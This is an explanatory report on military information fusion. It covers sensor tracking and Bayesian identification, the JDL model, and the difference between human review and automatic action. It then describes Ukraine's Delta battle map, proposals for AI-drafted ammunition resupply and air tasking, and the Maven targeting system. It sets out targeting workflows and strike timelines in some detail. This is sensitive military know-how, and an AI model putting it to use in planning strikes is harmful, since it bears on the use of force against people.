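# Military information fusion and the case for human review

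## What information fusion does and who acts on the result

Information fusion combines data from several sources into a better estimate of what is there, what it is and what it is doing. Armed forces use it to turn reports from radars, satellites, drones, intercepted radio signals and people into one account of events. *What is Sensor Data and Information Fusion?*, an online introduction from the University of Bonn, gives in full a 2001 definition by James Llinas, a professor at the University at Buffalo and the first president of the field's international society. Llinas defines fusion as associating, correlating and combining data from one or more sources to refine estimates of the observed things' characteristics, behaviour and the events they take part in. He adds that engineers sometimes build fusion as a "Fully Automatic process" and sometimes as a "Human-Aiding process" for analysis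 or decisions.

A machine can combine data and act on the result by itself, or it can show the result to a person, who looks at it before anything happens. These arrangements are very different, though the calculations may be identical in both.

Llinas's lecture slides, *Information Fusion*, date the field to about the 1970s, when defence and intelligence agencies had more sensor data than they could digest and wanted a way to compress it. Users later asked for help with decisions. According to the University of Bonn, the earliest large projects served air defence against missiles and low-flying bombers, and later influenced civilian air traffic control.

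### From separate reports to one track

Suppose a coastal radar and a drone both report an aircraft near a harbour. Software has to convert the reports to a common time and coordinate system before anyone can combine them. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 500 metres in two seconds, so a two-second difference between the sensors' clocks can cause a larger error than either sensor makes. A radar aligned one degree off true north will also place an aircraft 20 kilometres away about 350 metres to one side of its actual position.

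The software must next decide whether the reports concern the same aircraft. Engineers call this step association, and Llinas treats it as a core function of fusion. The software tries to assign each report to a track, which is a running record of one object's position, speed and supposed identity. It usually begins with a "gate", a rule that rejects a pairing if the report and track are too far apart to be a plausible match. It then scores the remaining pairings by closeness and looks for the best overall assignment.

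Whether two position reports are too far apart to describe the same aircraft depends on the sensors' accuracy. Suppose the radar's reports have a standard error of 100 metres and the drone's have one of 50 metres. (The standard error is the typical size of a mistake; about two thirds of reports fall within it.) If both sensors report the same aircraft, the typical gap between their reports is the square root of 100² + 50², or about 112 metres. A gap of 100 metres is therefore unremarkable, but a gap of 600 metres is more than five times the typical one, and two aircraft are the better explanation. Matching is harder when two aircraft fly 150 metres apart and every pairing of reports passes the gate. Hall (2012), in *Multisource information fusion for critical infrastructure situation awareness*, listed crowded surroundings and erratic manoeuvres among the remaining difficulties of tracking.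 A wrong match can also cause later errors by attaching one aircraft's speed or identity to another's track.

Once the software has matched the reports, it can estimate the position. It takes a weighted average in which each report counts in proportion to the inverse of its variance, the variance being the square of the standard error. The radar's variance is 10,000 and the drone's is 2,500, so the drone's report gets four times the weight of the radar's: 80% against 20%. If the radar puts the aircraft 12,000 metres from the harbour and the drone puts it at 12,100, the combined estimate is 12,080 metres. The inverse variances add up:

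1/σ² = 1/100² + 1/50² = 0.0005, so σ² = 2,000 and σ ≈ 45 metres.

The combined estimate is accurate to 45 metres, only slightly better than the 50 metres of the better sensor alone. Adding a poor sensor to a good one adds little accuracy if both measure the same thing. Larger gains come from combining sensors that measure different things, such as a radar that measures distance well and an infrared camera that measures direction well.

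The underlying method is older than radar. In 1801 the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi found the small planet Ceres but soon lost it, and Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out its orbit from a few noisy observations by minimising the squared errors. Heinrich Olbers used the result to find Ceres again on 1 January 1802. The University of Bonn describes Gauss's procedure as a limiting case of the Kalman filter, one of the main algorithms in modern tracking. The filter projects the last estimate forward to the time of the next measurement, allows for the uncertainty added since then, and averages the projection with the new measurement, using the same kind of weighting as above. It repeats this cycle with each new report.

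### What the object is

Knowing an aircraft's position is not enough to establish whose it is. Some evidence comes from dedicated equipment, chiefly identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. Other evidence comes from radio emissions, flight behaviour, images or a witness. None of it is conclusive, since an aircraft that gives no IFF reply may be an enemy or a friendly aircraft with broken IFF equipment.

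Fusion systems commonly handle such evidence with Bayes' theorem, which combines what people believed before the data came in (the prior probability) with how well each hypothesis explains the data (the likelihood). The calculation is easiest in odds. Suppose that 1 in 100 objects in an area of airspace is hostile, so the odds that any one of them is hostile are 1 to 99. A radio intercept station then reports one object as hostile. The station makes such reports 20 times as often about hostile objects as about harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 20, which multiplies the odds to 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. If an observer on the coast, whose reports have a likelihood ratio of 10, independently reports the same object as hostile, the odds become 200 to 99, or about 67%.

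Suppose 100 of 10,000 objects are hostile. The intercept station flags 80% of the hostile objects and 4% of the harmless ones, and the observer flags 80% and 8%. The station then flags 80 hostile objects and 396 harmless ones, and the observer also flags 64 of those 80 and about 32 of those 396. About a third of the 96 or so objects that both sources call hostile are therefore harmless. The prior, meaning the share of all objects that are hostile, matters as much as the sources do. If it were 1 in 1,000, an object flagged by both sources would have only about a 17% chance of being hostile; if it were 1 in 10, the chance would be about 96%.

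The same population shows the two ways of going wrong. A false alarm means treating something harmless, friendly or civilian as a threat or target. A miss means failing to recognise or stop a real threat. Whoever sets the rule for raising an alarm exchanges one for the other:

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Either source reports the object as hostile | about 1,156 | 4 |
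| The intercept station reports it as hostile | 396 | 20 |
| Both sources report it as hostile | about 32 | 36 |

Better sources improve the whole table, but they do not pick the row. That choice depends on what each kind of error costs.

All of these figures assume that the sources are independent, meaning that when the intercept station is wrong about an object, the observer is no more likely than usual to be wrong about it too. Suppose instead that the observer never saw the aircraft and only passed on what the intercept station had told him. His report then adds nothing, and the probability that the object is hostile stays at about 17%. Software that doesn't account for this will multiply the odds by 10 anyway and display 67%, so a probably harmless object appears probably hostile with no new evidence. Treating two reports as independent when both rest on the same source is called double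 counting. Partial overlap, as when two analysts work from different images but share a mistaken map, usually causes a smaller error of the same kind.

Double counting also affects position estimates. If the drone's report arrives twice by different routes and the software treats the copies as separate measurements, it will give an error of 35 metres when the real one is still 50. The estimated position does not change, so nobody has a reason to be suspicious.

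The remedy is to record where each piece of information came from, which specialists call its pedigree. In *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, a 2004 conference paper, Llinas, Bowman and colleagues held that successful fusion over networks depends on pedigree and context as well as on the fusion functions themselves. Pedigree is easier to record for radars than for people. In his slides, Llinas shows how errors can enter a soldier's spoken report when the soldier perceives something, when he describes it, when the microphone picks up his words, when software turns them into text and when other software extracts facts from the text. He also distinguishes direct observation from third-party reporting, in which one rumour can appear as three separate confirmations. Human reports are still worth including because, as Hall points out, an observer can often infer identity, intent and dealings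 between people, which standard sensors do not measure.

### Situations, threats and the JDL levels

A commander who knows where an aircraft is and roughly what it is still wants to know what it is part of and what it might do. In the late 1980s, a group under the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US government committee that oversaw defence research, drew up a model of fusion to sort these questions. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (Gutiérrez, Rampérez and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, calls the model the de facto standard. The version below follows revisions that several of the model's creators have since proposed, and uses the harbour aircraft as the example.

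| JDL level | What the system estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signals and features | Whether an echo stands out from the clutter of the waves |
| 1 | Single objects | The aircraft's position, speed and identity |
| 2 | Situations: relations among objects | Whether it is flying together with two others, or taking directions from a ship |
| 3 | Impacts and threats | Whether it could reach the harbour on this course, and what would follow |
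| 4 | The system's own state | Whether the radar has drifted out of alignment |

Every level can involve preparing data, associating them and estimating from them, and only the things being associated change. At Level 1 the software matches observations to objects, at Level 2 it matches objects to one another, and at Level 3 it compares the situation with somebody's goals. Llinas and colleagues note that a mechanised infantry brigade can be a single object at Level 1 and a situation with internal structure at Level 2.

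The model's developers have spent years denying that they meant each level to wait for the one below, though the numbering suggests it. Alan Steinberg and four co-authors, including Llinas, returned to the point in *Perspectives On Information Fusion* (2023), the magazine of the International Society of Information Fusion. They wrote that data may flow between any levels in any order, and that machine learning may infer a situation directly from raw measurements. They were also cheerful about the model's authority, writing, "We made it up."

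People can perform any of the functions in information fusion, so a system does not become a human-aiding one merely because a person does some of the matching. The revised model also separates estimating from controlling. The original Level 4 mixed the two, because it covered both judging how well the system was working and redirecting its sensors. In the revised model, fusion ends with an estimate, and any response, from turning a camera to firing a missile, is a separate function that the same machine may or may not perform.

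Machines also handle some levels better than others. Physics constrains an aircraft's movement, so software can predict its position a few seconds ahead with some confidence. Intentions are harder to predict. Hall found limited progress in automating Level 2 and, apart from physical processes such as target motion, very few predictive models for Level 3. He wrote before large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft text in ordinary language. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes military systems in which deep learning picks out tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds, and LLMs that vendors advertise for writing briefings on the overall situation. Machines therefore now produce Level 2 and Level 3 statements in quantity, but that is not evidence that the statements are right, and a fluent paragraph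 about an enemy's intent does not include a standard error to show how uncertain it is.

### Why one technique serves so many tasks

Every sensor has gaps. Radar works at long range and measures distance well, but it transmits, so an enemy can detect it. Infrared cameras transmit nothing and measure direction precisely, but they measure distance poorly. In a teaching chart by Llinas, radar, infrared and optical sensors, and command and intelligence sources each get a weak or middling grade in at least one column, while the fused result is good in every column. The chart presents an aim and includes no test results, but its logic is sound where the weaknesses differ. The gain is then much larger than the five metres in the harbour example. Combining distance from the radar with direction from the camera, for instance, can fix a position that neither could fix well alone.

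Having several sources also makes it possible to check one against another. If the radar shows an aircraft and the camera shows empty sky, people can tell that something is wrong, even if they don't yet know what. Deception also becomes harder. A metal reflector can produce the radar echo of a ship, but not the heat of its engines or its radio traffic, so an enemy who wants to fool all three sensors has to fake all three signals consistently. This protection fails if the system takes the object's identity from one source and copies it into the others.

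There is a human reason besides. The University of Bonn describes fusion as compensating for flagging attention in routine work and for people's limited memory and reaction speed, which leaves them free for overall judgement. Nearly every branch of a military has staff who are short of all three. The main uses run as follows:

- Air defence units combine radar tracks, IFF replies and flight plans to tell an attacker from an airliner.
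- Submarine hunters combine faint sonar contacts with knowledge of how sound travels through the local water, because a single contact rarely settles where a submarine is.
- Targeting staffs combine images, intercepted signals and informants' reports to establish what a building or vehicle is before anyone strikes it.
- Supply staffs combine stock records, usage reports and the positions of convoys to foresee which unit will run short.
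- Attack-warning centres compare satellite detections of missile launches with radar tracks to judge whether an attack is under way.
- Disaster relief teams combine aerial images, instrument readings and messages from residents to decide where to send help first.

*An introduction to multisensor data fusion* (Hall and Llinas, 1997) lists medical diagnosis and the monitoring of complex machinery alongside battlefield surveillance. Gauss's weighting works the same way for a tumour, a gearbox or a submarine, but the applications differ in what action follows and how soon it has to happen.

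### Who acts on the estimate

Gutiérrez and colleagues observe that research on improving fusion always aims for the best possible measurement of the surroundings but does not always consider the decision that the measurement is meant to serve. There are broadly three arrangements for making that decision.

In decision support, a system presents information or advice to people, who decide whether to act. Wood and colleagues trace such systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. They discuss them separately from autonomous weapons because an objection to one often does not hold for the other. In automatic action, a system acts on its own assessment without waiting for a person's approval. Some automatic systems let a person stop the action before it takes effect, while others offer no veto or too little time to use one.

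These differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. Under decision support, nothing happens without the operator's approval, so an operator who is overloaded or asleep causes misses. Automatic action with a veto reverses that default. The system goes ahead unless the operator stops it, so the same operator lets false alarms through. Automatic action without a veto leaves both kinds of error to whoever set the rule beforehand.

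The US Department of Defense uses one term for weapons that act automatically, whether or not an operator can veto the action. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition expressly includes weapons that operators supervise and can override. The department's policy also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase cannot mean that a person must approve every shot, because the policy allows for weapons that fire unless someone intervenes. There is no agreed international definition of autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026),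 which advises the US Congress.

The American definitions may be about to change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS wants the update to treat the chain of software behind a strike, from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system in its own right. This has some merit, because if software has found the object, identified it, ranked it and proposed the weapon, a person who clicks "approve" may contribute very little, and a definition based only on the click will classify the whole arrangement as decision support. However, an inspector can at least verify the click, whereas a person's real contribution is hard to measure. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions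 Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, argues for tightening the existing terms instead, because people already routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a system's work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and proposed deciding separately how far to automate each. Much of the confusion comes from asking whether a whole system is automatic, when the same system can fuse information automatically and still need human review before it acts. An air defence computer may build every track and compute every probability without help, but launch nothing until an officer turns a key. Conversely, people may piece together the intelligence by hand over several weeks, then program a weapon to attack whatever matches the description.

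### Time for review

Review means that a person or group checks the available information before an action is taken. Whether review is possible depends first on how much time is left before the last useful moment to act, after subtracting the time needed for detection, transmission and carrying out the action.

A missile flying at 300 metres per second towards a ship whose radar can pick it up at 30 kilometres will arrive 100 seconds after detection. If the system needs 10 seconds to form a reliable track and 5 to pass it to the commander, and the defending missile has to launch 25 seconds before impact, 60 seconds remain for review. If the attacking missile flies low and comes over the horizon at 12 kilometres, it arrives in 40 seconds, which leaves no time for review. Even with a redesigned display, the crew can then only allow automatic fire or go without a defence.

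The Department of Defense set a similar limit in the 2012 version of its directive, since replaced by the 2023 version. It allowed supervised weapons to select and engage targets automatically when defending crewed bases and vehicles locally against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but excluded people as targets. A saturation attack involves more incoming weapons than the defenders can deal with one by one. It also leaves less time to review each track, because reviewers might have to divide the same minute among twenty of them.

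Fusion can lengthen the time available for review. If a patrol aircraft shares its radar picture with the ship and this extends detection by 20 kilometres, the commander gains about 67 seconds, more than the whole review period in the first case. But fusion can also use up time, because waiting for each further report improves the estimate but leaves less time to review it. By contrast, a staff planning next week's fuel deliveries can wait for another report, telephone the unit concerned and decide the next day.

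Even with enough time, a reviewer who looks only at the fused picture has the same evidence that the software used, so his agreement is no more a second source than the coastal observer's was when he repeated the intercept station. He may also be inclined to agree with the software, a tendency known as automation bias. A reviewer adds something when he has access to information that the software lacked or ignored, such as the original image, an airline timetable, or a colleague who drove past the building yesterday.

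## Shared maps, ammunition supply and air tasking

Military planners often have hours or days before they must act. Ukraine's shared battle map, Delta, supports such planning, though troops also use it for strikes within minutes. Software for supplying ammunition and planning air missions would also support planning over hours or days, but so far it exists only as two American proposals.

### Delta, Ukraine's shared battle map

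In 2014 Ukrainian volunteers fighting Russian-backed separatists were trying out drones to find targets for the artillery. Their sightings reached the gunners through a chain of radio calls, and by then the targets had often gone. In *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front, Méheut and Konovalova (2026) recount how the group, Aerorozvidka, responded with Delta, a digital map on which troops could mark targets for one another. The army largely kept to paper maps and radios until Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The Ministry of Defence took over the software in 2023, and by the summer of 2025 the whole military was using it.

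Drones, satellites, fixed cameras, other sensors and reconnaissance units feed the map, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, published in December 2024. (CJADC2 is an American plan to link the sensors and commands of all the armed services.) Staff at centres in eight cities along the front combine the data.

Civilians also send in reports. When Russian columns were closing in on Kyiv in 2022, Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of Aerorozvidka, used Delta to combine other intelligence with tips from people who had watched tanks pass their houses. That March the government set up a chatbot, eVorog ("eEnemy"), which asks users what they saw, where and when. According to The Economist, a government app, Diia, confirms the user's identity, and the phone's satellite navigation confirms the location. In Rubryka's *‘YeVoroh’ chatbot proves effective as Ukrainians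 report hundreds of hostile activities weekly* (2025), the minister responsible, Mykhailo Fedorov, credited the Diia login with reducing false reports from Russian sources.

A login shows who sent a report, but not whether the sender can tell a Russian lorry from a Ukrainian one or whether the lorry is still there an hour later. Somebody therefore has to check the report against other sources. The Economist warned that failing to do so could mean wasting an attack on a site the enemy has left or, disastrously, striking one occupied by civilians. The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) runs a similar chatbot. In the SSU's *SSU’s chatbot helps destroy hundreds of enemy military vehicles*, the agency's cyber security chief said that staff had checked more than 100,000 messages against their own intelligence, drone flights and satellite data before passing information to the artillery.

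Civilian reporting has fallen off since the first year. The eVorog chatbot had received over 450,000 reports by December 2022, or about 50,000 a month. Ukrinform's *Ukrainians send 663,000 reports via chatbot to help Army* gives the total after three years, which means an average of about 8,000 a month after December 2022. The front had settled by then, so fewer people saw Russian columns drive past.

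Méheut and Konovalova watched one report enter the system. Software drew a red frame around a Russian soldier running along a tree line in a drone's video. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and Delta placed a diamond-shaped marker on the map for all nearby units. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, and the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

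Each object on the map comes with a classification, an image and details of the source, so anyone who doubts an entry can contact the person who made it. Fusion specialists ask for this kind of source information, or pedigree, and Delta presents it in a form that even a tired officer can use. If two units mark a howitzer 100 metres apart, an analyst can compare the pictures and call both units before counting two howitzers. Delta also deletes nothing, so one officer who clicked on a howitzer could see when somebody first sighted it, how often Ukrainian forces had attacked it and which units had done so.

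Access to Delta is tiered. Ground troops use it on phones and tablets, senior commanders see more, and the owner of a video stream decides who may watch it. Delta has about 250,000 users, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«دلتا»... «العين الرقمية» لأوكرانيا في حربها التكنولوجية مع روسيا*, which relays an investigation by Le Monde. UA.News' *Ukraina zapewni Niemcom dostęp do cyfrowego systemu bojowego DELTA* reports that Germany is to become the first partner country with access.

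### Automatic detection and the published figures

Software called Avengers searches video from drones and fixed cameras for Russian equipment. In September 2024 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported that the software was detecting about 12,000 pieces a week. People were still finding more then. Crews and analysts go through drone video together in Vezha, a part of Delta, and CSIS puts the number of objects found there at over 4,000 a day, or 28,000 a week, though some objects may be counted in both figures. By 2026 Delta was carrying more than 75,000 video streams a day with Avengers available on them, according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*.

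On screens at the front, the software frames Russian equipment in green and Ukrainian forces in blue, and uses orange when it cannot easily tell them apart. The orange frame is good design because it directs a person's attention to the cases where it is most likely to help. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) describes an AI model that NATO staff developed and are now integrating into Delta for eventual use at the front. The ministry's AI centre has built SPECTR, a chatbot that answers questions from the data in Delta and other software, and commanders will soon be able to try it when planning attacks.

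The ministry reports that troops were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month to the map in 2024. In 2026 they were adding more than eight million new objects of all kinds a month, or about three every second. No headquarters could examine each one before it appears, so most of the checking must be done by the person who makes an entry and the people who later rely on it. Recorded drone hits rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, according to *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system*, a report by the news site Censor.NET.

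None of these figures measures accuracy, which would require counting Avengers' false alarms and misses. If one detection in ten were wrong, 12,000 a week would include 1,200 false ones, and the published total would be the same. *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports an outside test that covered Avengers, but the assessors checked over 160 information security requirements, not whether the objects Avengers frames in green are Russian tanks.

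Units also benefit from what they report. They earn points for confirmed hits, and the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework* describes points for reporting distant targets, with more if someone confirms a hit. Points encourage the reporting that the map depends on, but they also reward exaggerated claims. The ministry says it verifies hits, and the accuracy of the reports depends a good deal on how strictly it does so.

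Correct entries can also mislead. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has complained that Delta shows where Russian troops have entered but does not mark raiding parties or Russian losses, so a foreign partner may think an area is occupied when fighting there continues. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds "eyes" of Ukraine's partners with phantom advances* presents this as Russian manipulation, but its example is an omission, not a forged entry. In the JDL model's terms, the map can be right about the objects (Level 1) while a reader draws the wrong conclusion about the situation (Level 2). A call to the brigade there can correct that conclusion.

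A staff planning next week's operation from satellite images has time for such a call, but there is less time during a strike. A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that the first artillery rounds used to come at least 20 minutes after a unit reported an enemy position, and now come after three to five. This is one officer's account, but it is consistent with the software's purpose. The faster response catches targets before they move, but it also removes most of the time anyone would have had to question the report.

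### One request for ammunition

Delta also handles supplies. Through a pilot module called Order Desk, soldiers enter what they need and where, and can follow the request from approval to delivery without searching through chat messages and phone calls. In its first month and a half they filed more than 10,000 requests for almost 500 tonnes of goods, according to UA.News' *W systemie bojowym DELTA uruchomiono funkcję śledzenia dostaw sprzętu na pozycje*. Order Desk tracks requests that people have made, while a more ambitious system would predict the need and draft the order and the delivery plan.

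That is the first of two proposals from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) start from the Maven Smart System, which 20 people in an American corps used to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. They then look for other staff work that might shrink as much. They state that the systems they propose do not exist, so the benefits they describe are expectations, drawn from Maven and from parcel companies.

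Suppose an artillery battalion has 900 shells and fires 300 a day, so its stock will last 72 hours. Under the present process, the battalion sends up a LOGSTAT, a regular report of its stock, rate of use and expected needs for the next one to three days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. If another office then adds targets that raise the battalion's firing to 450 shells a day from the second day, the 600 shells left after the first day will last only 32 hours, and the guns will run out after 56 hours in total. Nobody in the supply chain will know this until somebody compares the fire plan with the stock report.

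Supply staff then check the incoming reports by hand, ask around to find out which depots have the right shells, and write the order. Next, to plan the delivery, they need to know which lorries and crews are free, which roads are open and safe, and what the commanders whose areas the convoy will cross think of the plan. Much of this happens by voice, email and chat.

In the proposed version, Maven would do the comparison. It already holds current and planned targets. With stock reports in the same system, it could recalculate the battalion's 56 hours as soon as the fire plan changed. With data on depots and transport, it could also keep an up-to-date draft order ready for a commander to review and send. Routing software would produce a delivery plan in minutes. Parcel companies solve a similar problem every day, but the army is still developing tools for routing across country and under threat.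 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that staff could use the time saved to respond faster or to spend longer reviewing the plan and trying alternatives.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

American forces plan each day of air missions through the Joint Air Tasking Cycle, which takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of flying and routinely covers hundreds of targets. The timeline dates from the Vietnam War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a CSET author saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated by waits of three or four days to hit a few dozen new priority targets. A faster process exists for unexpected targets, but commanders hold back only a few aircraft for it.

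The stages overlap, and the proposal concentrates on the middle ones:

| Stage | Hours before flying starts | What software could do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | Outside the proposal | Set aims and priorities |
| Developing and ranking targets | 60–36 | Keep all the information on each target in one current file | Decide which targets belong on the list and in what order |
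| Choosing weapons | 48–18 | Show which weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers are available | Match weapon to target and plan the mission in detail |
| Allocating aircraft | 48–18, together with the stage above | Draft the whole schedule and rework it after a change | Review the schedule and choose among options |
| Writing the orders | 18–12 | Fill in call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times | Review and approve |
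| Flying the missions | 0, for 24 hours | Outside the proposal | Direct the missions and adapt to events |
| Assessing results | During and after | Outside the proposal | Judge what the strikes achieved |

Choosing a weapon takes judgement. The right weapon for a building depends on whether the commander wants to disable the building temporarily, disable it permanently, or destroy its contents and leave it standing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software could make this choice reliably and would leave it to experienced planners.

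The CSET paper predicts the largest gains in allocation. Aircraft, crews, escorts and tankers have to be planned together, so one late target can upset the whole plan, which is why staff close the target list 36 hours before flying. Software could quickly work out the resulting changes and offer several solutions. The paper suggests that allocation might then take a few hours instead of the 12 to 18 it infers from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers. It also says that software would speed up steps that now take 60 of the 72 hours. That figure appears to be the sum of stages lasting 24, 30 and 6 hours, but these partly overlap and count down from hour 60 to hour 12, a span of 48 hours. The saving would still be large, but only a trial can show how much of it would remain after bad weather, broken aircraft and changes of mind at headquarters.

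### Data in local files

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider the software the easier part, since companies already run scheduling systems of this size. Access to data is the greater obstacle in both cases. They imagine a target that needs four long-range cruise missiles that only specially qualified crews may use. The software finds a squadron with two suitable aircraft and two free pilots. Unless the pilots' qualifications are in the database, somebody still has to call the squadron and ask.

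The information exists, but it sits in spreadsheets, slides and notebooks at squadrons, depots and transport companies, which often regard it as their own administrative records. At almost every command visited or consulted, somebody joked that Microsoft Office was the main weapon system. Units are understandably reluctant to share their files, because outsiders may misread the figures or find mistakes in them. A Pentagon review called for common data standards twenty years ago, and the defence secretary issued another instruction to share data in January 2026. Sharing has improved a great deal for intelligence and the positions of friendly units, but very little for shells, lorries, spare parts and aircrew.

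Delta began as a map on which troops entered their own sightings for others to use immediately, so they worked from the shared copy from the start. In early 2026, Ukraine's forces replaced two paper forms for drone missions with direct entry into Delta. People keep a record more carefully when they need it themselves, and a second report filed only for a distant headquarters tends to fall behind.

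Missing data can do worse harm than delaying a plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that much material relevant to targeting staff is unstructured, and that the volume of data and the pace of the work make it extremely hard to take in by hand. A plan can be complete by every measure in its database and still omit the report that families have moved into a building.

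### What review costs

Suppose a battalion's guns will run out of shells in 56 hours, and loading and driving the lorries takes 16. The resupply order must then go out within 40 hours, which leaves time for a two-hour review of the draft. Automatic dispatch would save those two hours, but the shells would arrive in time either way. An error in the draft does no harm if somebody catches it before the lorries leave.

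If the cycle shortens, review takes up a larger share of it. A proper review of an air plan that took six hours, for example, would fill a twelfth of a 72-hour cycle but half of a 12-hour one. By CSET's estimate for allocation, once software drafts the schedule in minutes, most of the few hours that remain are review and revision, so anyone who wants to go faster has little else to cut. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include this among the risks they identify. They fear that leaders who see information move quickly will underestimate the people and time that difficult judgements need, and that headquarters with smaller staffs will cope badly if the system fails.

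The other listed risks concern the quality of the review. People may show automation bias, think less critically when they hand work to a machine, or stop checking because the system supposedly "already cross-checks everything". The data may be incomplete, deliberately corrupted or unlike the AI's training data. An AI model can also generate false information or give a wrong classification with high confidence. The proposals provide some protection by limiting language models to narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of documents for allies. They also call for trained operators and continuous testing.

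Errors that pass from one plan to the next are harder to catch. Suppose the battalion reported 900 shells when it had 600. It will run out after 40 hours, so the order must leave within 24. If a reviewer thinks he has 40 hours to release the order and does so at hour 30, the lorries will arrive six hours late. He will see nothing wrong in the draft, because it follows correctly from the figure in the database. The next draft will start from the same figure, subtract the shells fired and add those delivered, so the database will overstate the stock by 300 shells until somebody counts it.

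Outdated information is more dangerous in air planning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe new information that moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, which records places that forces must not attack. A planner with an old copy of either list may still send aircraft there. A single shared database removes that danger, which is a strong argument for building one. But when two copies differ, people have a reason to ask which is right. If the shared entry is wrong, every office sees the same error, with no conflicting entry on screen to reveal it. A reviewer with a day to spare can still check a recent photograph of the site or call the battalion for a count.

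## The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI software for intelligence and targeting. It puts information from many sources on one map, marks possible targets, and helps staff choose a weapon and order a strike. It counts as decision support because people decide what to strike. Staff who use it to find and strike targets may have only minutes to check a doubtful entry, while staff who plan air missions three days ahead have time to telephone a squadron about one.

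Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to bring AI to the troops. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which sells software for combining data, took its place. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, adapted the system for artillery in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the first trial, in August 2020, did not go very well, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting.

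### From a drone image to a strike

Drones and satellites record far more than people can watch. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Maven can take in such images along with ground radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 it drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown.

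Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked under some trees. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of the 18th Airborne Corps for CSET, describes much the same steps as CSIS. Together they give this sequence:

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Brings the feeds together on one map | Choose which recognition software to run on them |
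| Recognition | Finds the launcher in the video and draws a yellow box around it | Nothing, unless they switch the software off |
| Validation | Shows the labelled image to an analyst | Check that the label is right |
| Choosing the target | Shows friendly forces and civilians in the area, as far as the data include them | Decide whether the launcher is a lawful target and how urgent it is |
| Choosing the weapon | Proposes and ranks aircraft and other weapons, with time to strike, distance and fuel | Compare the options and pick one |
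| Approval | Passes the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse it |
| Strike and assessment | Passes on the order, then shows new images and stores damage reports | Fire the weapon and judge what it hit |

Recognition software learns from labelled pictures what a launcher looks like. It normally scores each possible object and draws a box around it only if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold finds more launchers but also puts boxes around more lorries. Human validation can remove the boxes around lorries, but it can't recover missed launchers, because analysts validate only what the software has boxed. Somebody would have to notice a missed launcher in the raw video, and the Pentagon bought the software because nobody has time to watch it all.

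The number of people who check a strike depends on how a command arranges the work. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, one user selects a target, compares weapons and orders the strike without leaving the program. Probasco describes a longer route, from analysts to the officers who choose targets, then up the chain of command and on to the firing unit. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that users of such systems can redesign the sequence and run some steps in parallel. If an officer picks an aircraft while an analyst is still checking whether the target is a launcher, the strike will be ready sooner. But if the analyst has doubts, people may be reluctant to call off a strike that already has an aircraft assigned.

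### What LLMs add

Recognition software produces thousands of separate detections. LLMs help staff work out what these detections mean together, a task that belongs to Levels 2 and 3 of the JDL model. Sean Batir was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government. He told Manson that LLMs can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible responses.

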